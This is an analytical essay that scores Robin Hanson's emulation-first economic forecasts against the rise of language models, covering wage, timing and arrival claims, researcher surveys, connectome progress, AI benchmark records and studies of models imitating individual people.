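# How Forecasts of a Brain-Emulation Economy Fared After Language Models Came First

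## The emulation-first forecasts and how to score them

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular person's scanned brain works, closely enough to answer a question or approach a job as that person would. Nobody has yet made one from a human brain. Building one would take fast parallel computers, a scan fine enough to show which brain cells of which type connect to which others, and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has led the small literature on how such software would change an economy, and he calls each emulation an "em".

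His favorite comparison is with moving an old computer program to a new machine. A programmer can study the program and rewrite it from scratch, or she can write an emulator, a layer that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it. Brain emulation would likewise move a mind to a computer without anyone needing to understand how the mind works.

Developers make a language model by training a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict text, mostly written by people. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. No stage involves scanning a brain. The trained numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working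 from. The loop continues over many steps until the task is done or someone stops it.

Ems and language models are both files, so anyone who has the files and the hardware can copy them. A new copy of an em would have every memory and habit of the original up to the moment of copying, and the two would then diverge as they lived separate lives. A new copy of a model's weights is the same trained system, without a personal history. Developers ordinarily don't change the weights while a model works, so its running agents differ mainly in the text and files they have in front of them. To duplicate an agent halfway through a task, an operator copies that text and those files as well. In both cases, one more worker costs only the hardware that runs it. "Copyable worker" here means any such worker, whether em or AI agent.

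### The literature from 1994 to 2018

The economic forecasts begin with *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay in the small futurist magazine *Extropy*. Hanson asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains, creating what he then called "uploads" and later "ems", before they learned to design intelligence. He had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest tasks engineers would ever face. If so, computers as powerful as the brain would exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think, and copying a brain would get around the difficulty. Copies need no upbringing and can start work at once, so their number could grow about as fast as factories turn out hardware, and wages would fall. Hanson ended by advising readers to shift their savings so that they depended less on wages. In a footnote he considered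 the opposite order of events, adding that the same strategy suits a world in which AI comes before uploads.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made the engineering case at length in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a 2007 workshop in which Hanson took part. They use "emulation" only for a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of a system, and call a model with only some of them a simulation. Their central hypothesis is that emulating a brain requires a complete database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state, but not an understanding of how the whole produces thought. They kept economics out of the workshop and cited Hanson for it, so the social forecast came largely from him.

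Hanson brought that forecast to a wide audience of engineers in June 2008 with IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He guessed that copying the brain offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Owners would train a few machines intensely and then copy the best ones. Most of the essay concerns economic growth, which he expected to speed up enormously. That year he also debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single AI project could overtake everyone else.

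In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, proposed saving an em's state at the moment when it works best. An operator would start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. It works only if the copies accept being deleted, so he expected competition to favor "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Hanson replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*.

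*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) then expanded the idea into a description of a whole society. A revised paperback in 2018 had 18% more text and 42% more citations. Hanson assumed cheap emulation and applied the standard findings of economics and other fields to the result, area by area.

The scenario begins sometime within about a century, when companies scan the brains of a small number of highly productive people, at first destroying the brains in the process, and rent out the labor of the copies, called ems. Other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability, so demand for em labor is high. Ems multiply until almost all wages are within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware rental and utilities. Most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. Spurs, copies that exist for one short task and then end or retire,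 do most of the work. Ems live in a few hot, dense cities of computing hardware, work in virtual offices, and typically run at about a thousand times human speed. The economy doubles every few weeks. Humans can no longer earn wages, but those who own capital live comfortably at the margins as it grows very fast. The era lasts a year or two by the human calendar.

### A forecast whose condition has not come true

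Most of this is a conditional forecast, a claim about what follows if some condition comes true. The condition is the emulation-first scenario, in which brain emulations (ems) become cheap before any other kind of software can do most human work. That has not happened. Strictly speaking, nothing that happens in a world without ems, including progress in language models, can contradict the statement "if ems come first, wages fall to hardware cost." But the statement is also useless in that world unless some of the reasoning behind it still applies.

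We can use language models to test some of Hanson's forecasts. Ems are both human minds and workers that an owner can copy, but copyable workers need not have human minds. If Hanson reached a conclusion from copying alone, it should hold for any copyable workers. If the conclusion also depends on ems having human minds, language models provide little evidence about it.

Hanson draws this line himself in a talk about *The Age of Em*. He first covers what is true "for any sort of robot": a computer file can last indefinitely, travel at the speed of light and multiply, and once machines that can do a person's job are cheap to make, wages fall to the cost of making them. He later starts again from the premise that ems are "psychologically humans" and draws a separate set of conclusions about temperament, marriage and belief. Similarly, in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values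 of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) made the superorganism argument about intelligent software in general, not only brain emulations.

The forecasts contain three kinds of claim. Arrival claims are about which technology comes first, human-mind claims follow from ems being people, and copying claims follow from workers being copyable.

Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level software because he thought ordinary software was improving slowly. He used to ask AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in the last twenty, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically told him 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Which will arrive first is formally still an open question, since no software yet does most human work, but his estimate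 of software progress can already be checked against the record since 2020.

Hanson's forecast that ems will reverse the modern drift away from religion is a human-mind claim. He gives two reasons. People at subsistence income have historically lived under strong social pressure, much of it religious, and the drift began as people got rich. Investors would also copy the most productive humans, and religious belief goes along with productivity. Both reasons apply only to someone who grew up in a human culture and responds to poverty as people do. An AI agent that earns its owner just enough to pay for the hardware is therefore no evidence for or against the forecast, and neither is one that writes a moving prayer on request. Language models do pick up some human habits from human writing, so they can partly test some human-mind claims, but most can't be scored unless ems arrive.

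The price of work is the obvious case of a copying claim. Hanson's 1994 essay imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied as long as each copy can expect to earn enough for a life worth living. Even a few such uploads would keep copying until the wage for contract law fell near the lowest that any of them would accept. The same argument applies to AI agents. An owner adds copies as long as each one brings in more than it costs to run, and competition among owners pushes the price of the work toward the subsistence price, which just covers the cost of running one more copy. The argument is simpler for agents because an upload's wage must also be high enough for the upload to accept, while an agent's owner faces only the hardware bill. Companies already sell the work of AI agents, so prices can be compared with costs. A price above hardware cost would not immediately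 refute Hanson, though, because his essay allows that sellers might charge well above the cost of another copy to recover a large outlay on training.

Some forecasts are harder to sort. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans seem sufficient for very rapid growth, however they came about. This claim requires workers that are broadly capable as well as copyable. He pictures human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea, and growth takes off when the water covers a wide plateau, meaning a great many jobs at once. He expects such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are ems, because an em is about as good as a person at nearly everything. AI agents that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others might take over jobs gradually instead. These agents are clearly copyable but not clearly capable enough across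 tasks, so if growth stays ordinary, the forecast may be wrong, or the agents may still be too narrow to test it.

### Four verdicts, and ways to score unfairly

Each claim gets one of four verdicts, always in the same words.

A claim "held" if what it describes has happened since 2020 for the reason the forecaster gave. It "held for a different reason" if the outcome happened but had another cause. Hanson, for example, expected short-lived copies partly because a rested mind does better work than a tired one. If companies run AI agents as short-lived copies for reasons unrelated to fatigue, his claim held for a different reason. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reasoning, because being right by accident is no reason to trust a forecaster's next inference more. A claim "failed" if the conditions it needs are in place and something else happened, and an arrival claim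 "failed" if events have contradicted it. "Not yet testable" is for claims that need something that does not exist, and whoever uses it should be able to name the missing thing, so that the label isn't used to hide failures.

It is easy to score such forecasts badly, most often by reading a vague claim generously once the facts are in. When asked what might go wrong in an em world, Hanson told one audience that most of today's problems would have echoes there. Almost any future would fit a claim like that, so it deserves neither credit nor blame. A 1994 footnote is specific enough to score: "janitorial jobs should be safer longer than programmer jobs." It ranks two occupations and gives a reason (early uploads lack ordinary bodies). Claims like this deserve credit when they come true and blame when they don't.

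The score also depends on which wording counts, since Hanson's stated confidence in the arrival of ems varied a good deal by occasion. In 1994 he called the scenario "rather likely". MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy quoted him calling ems "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition. But *Age of Em Paperback*, his blog post on the paperback's release, claims only "at least a 5% chance" that something like ems is the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis is mostly right about what follows. The 5% is a minimum and covers both things being true together, so it does not flatly contradict the earlier statements. Still, if the scenario fails to occur, someone who called it likely has made a much larger mistake than someone who gave it a 5% chance. Editing also affected the wording. The 2008 magazine version opens by saying "we would be similarly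 amazed" at a future economy, after an upheaval that "I expect". Hanson noted on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had "might" and "may". It is fairest to score each claim at the strength he chose for it, using the softer wording where he has said it was his.

It also makes little sense to judge the book by whether every claim in it is right. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch brings up his estimate that a completely accurate forecast had odds of less than one in a thousand. Odds that low are possible even if each claim is likely to be true. Sixty-six independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, have a joint chance of 0.9 to the power 66, or just under one in a thousand, and the book makes far more than sixty-six. Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to derive another, so a reader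 can reject many of them and keep the rest. A miss on one detail therefore does little to discredit the others. For the same reason, many correct minor details lend little support to the big claims about wages and growth.

He also told Fitch that he was describing the new era's equilibrium, after people have got used to it, because transitions are harder to predict. The years since 2020 are at most the beginning of a transition, so it would be unfair to mark the wage claim "failed" just because wages have not collapsed. It would also be unfair to excuse every miss because the equilibrium lies ahead. When the end state is out of reach, usually only the direction of movement can be checked.

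Sandberg and Bostrom applied the computer scientist Nick Szabo's demand for a "falsifiable design" to the engineering of emulation. Under this standard, anyone proposing an untested technology should list the assumptions that no laboratory has checked, along with experiments that would check them. The economic forecasts came without such a list, so whoever scores them now has to write one after the fact, when hindsight can bias it. The best protection is to write down, before looking at the evidence, the claim in its author's published words, the properties of ems it depends on, and what observation would count against it.

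## Why emulation was expected first, and what arrived instead

The forecast that ems would come first rests on estimates of roughly a century for emulation and two to four centuries for other kinds of AI. Hanson put little weight on the first estimate. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that even if ems took many centuries, they would still arrive before human-level software of the usual kind, meaning algorithms that people code by hand, including statistical ones. So the forecast depends mostly on ordinary AI progressing slowly, and a few years of very fast progress in ordinary AI would count heavily against it.

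### Three technologies and no theory of thought

Emulation looked manageable because it needs only fast computers, fine scans and a good model of each type of brain cell. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to copy brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that understanding comes in degrees. People understand a great deal about eyes, ears and other systems that exchange signals with the brain, and engineers have built working replacements for many of them. An emulation would likewise replace the brain's own signal processing.

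The scan captures what makes one brain different from another. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares it to the weights of an artificial neural network, because the scan records which neurons connect to which and how strongly.

All of this assumes that the behavior of the larger system doesn't depend on what happens below some level of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. An accurate simulation of a laser can follow the overall pattern of light without following each atom, but a simulation of a turbulent fluid can't ignore small-scale detail in this way. Emulation won't work if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, and the roadmap treated whether they do as an open question of basic science.

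Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected emulation to require a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in a human brain by the calculations each part would need per second. They then extrapolated price trends to estimate the year when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to run the emulation in real time. Computing power per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

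| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Year, commodity trend | Year, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Adding voltages and ion channels within cells | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Adding concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten million, and nobody knew which row was right. Hanson's 1994 essay used 10^15 instructions per second as an illustration, a thousandth of the smallest figure in the table. A billion-dollar project would bring the dates forward by about 19 years on the commodity trend or 11 on the supercomputer trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the middle row is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

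These dates only mark when someone could afford the hardware, assuming price trends hold. (Later forecasters used similar estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive.) Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran many randomized scenarios that also accounted for funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

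The roadmap named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. It also noted that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. Hanson tried to develop such a measure.

### Asking researchers how far they had come

*AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that Hanson added to until 2017, lists the researchers' answers behind his estimate that AI had moved 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. He collected the answers in conversations at conferences and private events. He wanted researchers to judge their branch of AI as people defined it at the start of the twenty years, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

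| Subfield | Who and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Hanson and others at a conference, 2012 | 5–10% | none noticed |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none noticed |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none noticed |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given |
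| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster |
| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster in last 2–3 years |
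| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster in last 5 years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster in last 5 years |
| Explanations people can follow | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given |

The research group AI Impacts later worked through the individual answers, and its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI. At Hanson's rate, AI should have covered another 3.5 to 7% of the distance in the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026.

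The result already looked odd next to other surveys. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that when researchers named a date for human-level AI, they put it thirty or forty years away. One explanation she considered was that Hanson's small sample included researchers from slow subfields or people who are hard to impress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, noted in a review of such surveys that the participants were people Hanson "happened to ask."

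AI Impacts used a larger survey to check whether Hanson's result depended on whom he had asked. In 2016 it put nearly the same question to machine learning researchers, and 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Hanson suggested looking only at people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, as he had done. The median rose to 142 years, though that group had only eight people. Among those with less than ten years, it was 24 years.

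Hanson could take this as support for listening to veterans, who have seen fads come and go. But AI Impacts offered another explanation, that most of the progress was recent. If so, a veteran's twenty-year average includes many slow years that a newcomer's doesn't, and is a poor guide to the next twenty. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought their subfield was speeding up. In Hanson's own list, everyone he asked from mid-2015 onward who commented on the pace reported recent acceleration, which a straight-line extrapolation doesn't account for.

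The method also treated AI as a set of separate subfields and took progress in the typical subfield as the measure of the whole. Peter McCluskey objected to this in *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post about Hanson's book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. The median subfield is informative if human-level AI needs success in most subfields, but much less so if success in one can make the others obsolete, and McCluskey expected a few good subfields to do that. Hanson's rule of judging fields by their old definitions was a sensible guard against cherry-picking, but it kept the survey from detecting this possibility. McCluskey has since turned out to be largely right. One type of system, the language model, now draws analogies, answers questions and explains its answers, tasks that had separate research communities when Hanson was asking. Even Cardie's 20% for language, the most optimistic answer from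 a subfield still short of human ability, implied another eighty years.

### Whether ems would quickly build other AI

Even if ems came first, the em era might be too short to matter. Some readers told Hanson that ems would produce ordinary human-level AI within hours of arriving. He answered in the Overcoming Bias post by counting doublings of the economy. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI research at past rates amount to twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take only ten months in an em economy that doubles every month. But Hanson expected ems to run fast enough to experience a career of a century or more during each doubling, so ten doublings would give them at least a thousand years of social change.

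In the extreme version of the objection, a million ems work on AI, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher and running a million times faster than a human. If the world has had about a thousand average AI researchers at any one time, research effort would increase by a factor of a hundred billion, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson had several replies. An em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so this research team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, and the em economy would need to grow a great deal before it could pay for them. Similar teams would speed up research in most other areas too, so AI would not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. Copies of a star researcher would also achieve less than expected, since luck and choice of topic explain part of any star's record. And research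 has diminishing returns. Hanson wrote that, where economists have measured it, progress is closer to proportional to the square root of the number of researchers than to the number itself, so four times the researchers yield about twice the progress. If returns were proportional, countries that spend more on formal research should grow much faster than others, and they don't.

The square root helps Hanson's case less than he suggests. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by 316,000 is a little over eight hours, roughly what his critics claimed. His case depends instead on the cost argument, or on his further point that most useful innovation happens outside formal research. McCluskey objected on different grounds, citing an estimate by the economist Garrett Jones that a 40-point rise in IQ raises a country's productivity by 50%, and presuming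 that AI research depends on intelligence more than truck driving does. The very able minds selected for an em economy might then more than double the speed of AI progress, whereas Hanson expected ems to speed it up by less than a factor of two.

None of this can be settled without ems, so the claim that they would not quickly produce other AI is "not yet testable".

### What the doubters expected

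McCluskey put "maybe a 15% chance" on Hanson being basically right about the timing of other AI, given Hanson's assumptions about brain emulations (ems). He still thought the book would be valuable if a world dominated by ems lasted even ten years in the ems' subjective time.

Yudkowsky had expected AI to precede ems since before the 2008 debate, on more theoretical grounds. Some of the plainest doubts that ems would arrive first came from Hanson's own readers. Charlene Cobleigh Soreff, a commenter on his blog Overcoming Bias, agreed that brain cells could be modeled but questioned whether scanning a person would be a cheaper way to get economically useful skills than training a neural network. People were already training networks and finding them useful, while scanning required a new technology with very fine resolution, so she thought scanning would "lose the race with training neural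 nets." She was comparing the next step on each path, and the next step in training had paying customers, whereas Hanson compared the whole length of each path, which is much harder to estimate.

Hanson wrote that he remembered past demonstrations "that were similarly impressive relative to then-current abilities", and he expected the excitement of the mid-2010s to pass as earlier excitement had.

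### How far emulation has come

Emulation has made real progress on small animals. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, and it was still the only animal with a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, when the roadmap appeared. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

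*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed what had changed since 2008. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, mostly because AI now does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand. Recordings of living brains now contain about a hundred times as much data. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but no method has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal. Simulations with very simplified cells have approached the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors.

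In 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections and drives the virtual fly through several behaviors in a physics simulator. The company's own account, Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, describes an earlier model with the same wiring that predicted motor behavior with 95% accuracy but had no body. Each neuron follows a very simple rule, firing when its accumulated input passes a threshold.

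If the claim is correct, it supports the idea that wiring plus simple cell models can produce behavior without a theory of how the brain works. But it falls well short of what an economic forecast needs. The roadmap's test for an insect was an emulation that learns. If experimenters had trained the insect before scanning it, they could also check whether the emulation kept the training. Any fly can walk, so walking doesn't show that an emulation kept what one fly learned. An em's value lies in the skills of one particular person, which a model that behaves like a generic member of the species doesn't have.

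The main obstacles that Zanichelli and colleagues identify reflect the same problem. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large-scale simulation. Memory and the connections between chips are now bigger constraints than processing speed, and the more basic shortage is data. Nobody can reliably work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections alone, recordings and wiring maps from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and models mostly leave out the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. Researchers still can't say which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The claim that emulation doesn't require understanding the whole system is "not yet testable" because no emulation of any animal has been validated.

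Brain size is another obstacle. A mouse has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that priced a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. The total cost comes to roughly $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 each, the 100 billion neurons that the roadmap assumes for a human brain would cost $10 trillion. Automated checking could cut that sharply, and the per-neuron price has already fallen more than a hundredfold. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

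### How far other AI has come

AI progress is easiest to compare with the survey through tests that measure models against people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. The horizon grew more than two-hundredfold in the three years from GPT-4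 to Mythos.

Scores on two newer benchmarks rose even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026), the best model scored 0.5% or less. By September, the foundation had scored Astra at 62.7% under its standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

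Hanson's survey implied that AI should cover between an eighth and a quarter of one percent of the distance to human ability in six months. On the puzzles, it covered more than 60% in that time. The comparison is partly unfair to Hanson, because people design benchmarks around whatever current systems fail at. Scores therefore start near zero and rise fast, and passing such a test is a much smaller achievement than doing most human jobs. These tests also don't require hands, and robotic grasping was near the bottom of his list. Still, a field that covers 0.25 to 0.5% of the distance each year wouldn't go from failing at a three-hour software task to completing sixteen hours of such work as quickly as AI did, so the premise that other AI would advance slowly has failed, at least for mental work.

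The record also undermines Hanson's count of doublings, which assumed that AI would keep pace with innovation in the rest of the economy. Since 2020 the economy has had time for less than half of one fifteen-year doubling, or about 2% of the total he counted. AI has advanced much further than that relative to other sectors, without any help from ems.

Much of the later commentary attributes the failed forecast to a single surprise. *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023), a short forum post, argued that Hanson hadn't anticipated transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and proposed staffing a marketing department with agents as if they were ems. That explanation is correct but incomplete. The forecast was also a linear extrapolation from the answers of about fifteen people, which was reason to be wary of it even without foreseeing transformers.

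### Whether the race is over

Ems could still take over most human work before other software does, but Hanson has also defended a version of his forecast that depends less on which comes first. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that computers are gaining on human workers because computer hardware keeps improving while brains remain biological. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they would "take back" many of the mental tasks people had lost to computers. They might keep those tasks for a long time, because jobs vary so much that no one kind of software is likely to be best at them all.

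Because of this, Hanson raised his unconditional estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. The new estimate is for a somewhat different claim, that once ems are as cheap as the median human worker, a sizable share of world income will go to em labor. He thought even a 10% share would be enough. This claim could hold even if other software were by then doing most human work, which the emulation-first scenario rules out.

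This makes the forecast sturdier but harder to check before ems exist, so it is "not yet testable". One of its supporting assumptions now looks weaker. Hanson expected that artificial software would long need unrealistically large investments to match the brain on the tasks where brains excel. Advanced mathematics was surely one of those tasks, and the FrontierMath scores suggest that the investment needed has turned out to be realistic.

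Since language models arrived, he has also shortened his timeline for other AI. The outline of his conversation about ems and language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes the heading "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". Other headings describe benchmarks as poor predictors of economic performance, and automation as growing steadily while computing power grows exponentially. Sixty to ninety years is still long by the standards of most AI researchers, but far shorter than two to four centuries. Counted from the mid-2020s, it puts human-level AI between roughly 2085 and 2115. His guess for ems was within about a century of 2016, a period that ends at about the same time.

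By Hanson's own figures, the gap of centuries that made emulation seem likely to come first has mostly closed. The order of arrival is "not yet testable", because neither an em nor software that can do most human work exists.

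## Emulated minds and imitations of human text

Much of *The Age of Em* describes how ems would live, including what they would believe, whom they would love and how they would feel about their own copies. Hanson could write about this because an em takes its whole character from one human being. Language models also take a great deal from people, but they learn it from human text and end up with a different set of human traits.

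### Causes and outputs

An emulation copies the processes that cause one person's behavior, so an accurate emulation answers questions as that person would.

Training a language model uses only the results of such processes. At each point in a text, the training software adjusts the weights to make the word the writer chose more probable. The text comes from a vast number of people, and a passage is easier to predict if the network detects whether a nurse, a lawyer or a teenager wrote it. One set of weights can therefore continue the writing of many kinds of people. A user can choose among them by describing a character, whereas an em has only the character of the person it was copied from.

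Ems and language models respond differently when circumstances change. If an operator runs an em for two simulated days without sleep, it will make mistakes and lose its temper, provided the emulation includes whatever causes tiredness in the brain. A language model told that it has been awake for two days will write the way exhausted characters write, but the next instruction can make it stop.

| Trait | Em | Language model |
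|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What one person knew, including skills nobody wrote down | Much of what people have written, in every field |
| Language | One person's languages and habits of speech | Most written styles, on request |
| Biases | The person's own, along with their causes | Patterns common in the text, changed by later training |
| Motives | The person's own | Those that fit the character, changed by later training |
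| Lasting memory | Yes, and it keeps growing | Only what an operator saves as text or files |
| One identity | Yes, until someone copies it | No, the same weights can play many characters |
| Fatigue | Yes, unless engineers remove it | No |
| Wish to survive | Yes, if the person had one | Can write as someone who has one; whether more lies behind the words is disputed |

Language models have an advantage over ems in knowledge. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the weights of every current model as holding a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, from every school and age. No philosopher has read all of it, so an em of a philosopher would start with knowledge of only part of it.

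The training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant also moves it away from people. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, cite a finding by Marcel Binz and colleagues that such training makes models behave less like humans, whatever their size or family. (How readily developers can alter trained behavior is a subject of its own.)

### A model of one writer

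The distinction looks less clear when the text comes from a single person. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how they tested it. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, GPT-3 produced four answers to each, and 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's. People with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, while 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time.

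That is impressive for such an early model, but the test measures whether an answer sounds like Dennett and can't show whether the model would reach his conclusion on a matter he had never discussed. A model can imitate a writer's style without coming up with the ideas. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write in the voices of 30 living authors, using passages paired with descriptions of their content. The model learned to turn content that someone else had chosen into an author's prose.

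*Beyond Profile* (2025) describes CharacterBot, a model meant to imitate one writer's thought as well as his style. It was trained on 638 of his works from 17 essay collections. Its training tasks included rewriting plain text in his style, answering questions about his viewpoints, and extracting the main ideas from his essays. It beat the models its developers compared it with.

Even so, projects like these start with a model already trained on many people's writing, because one person's writing is far too little to teach a network language and general knowledge. They then adjust that model using the writer's works. A model adjusted on all his works is still an imitation, because where he left no opinion, it falls back on what people who write like him tend to think. An em would still have the brain that formed his other opinions.

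Employers pay for behavior, so they would have no reason to prefer an emulation of a person over a model that predicted that person perfectly in every new situation. A useful test is therefore how well a model predicts particular people in situations their records don't cover. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the natural standard is how well a person's own earlier answers predict their later ones. A good emulation should come close to that standard.

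### A thousand interviewed people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, applied nearly this standard. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their lives and their views on social issues. Participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 information about each person and told it to imitate them. They then asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes, without giving it the person's answers.

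| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Another model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. That measure is generous, because with the newer numbers, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on it. A fairer scale sets 0% at the accuracy of the most common answer and 100% at the participants' own consistency. On that scale, simulations built from both the interview and the surveys score about two-thirds.

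This is real information about individuals, but the model doesn't need much of it. After the researchers removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They report that the model sometimes finds an answer in the transcript and sometimes infers one. If a participant mentions that she is a full-time student, for example, it can infer that she probably has no workplace supervisor. That inference is reasonable, but making it doesn't reproduce the student's mind.

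In the economic games, where people had to act, the interviews didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and predicting that people would repeat their own earlier choices was off by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money.

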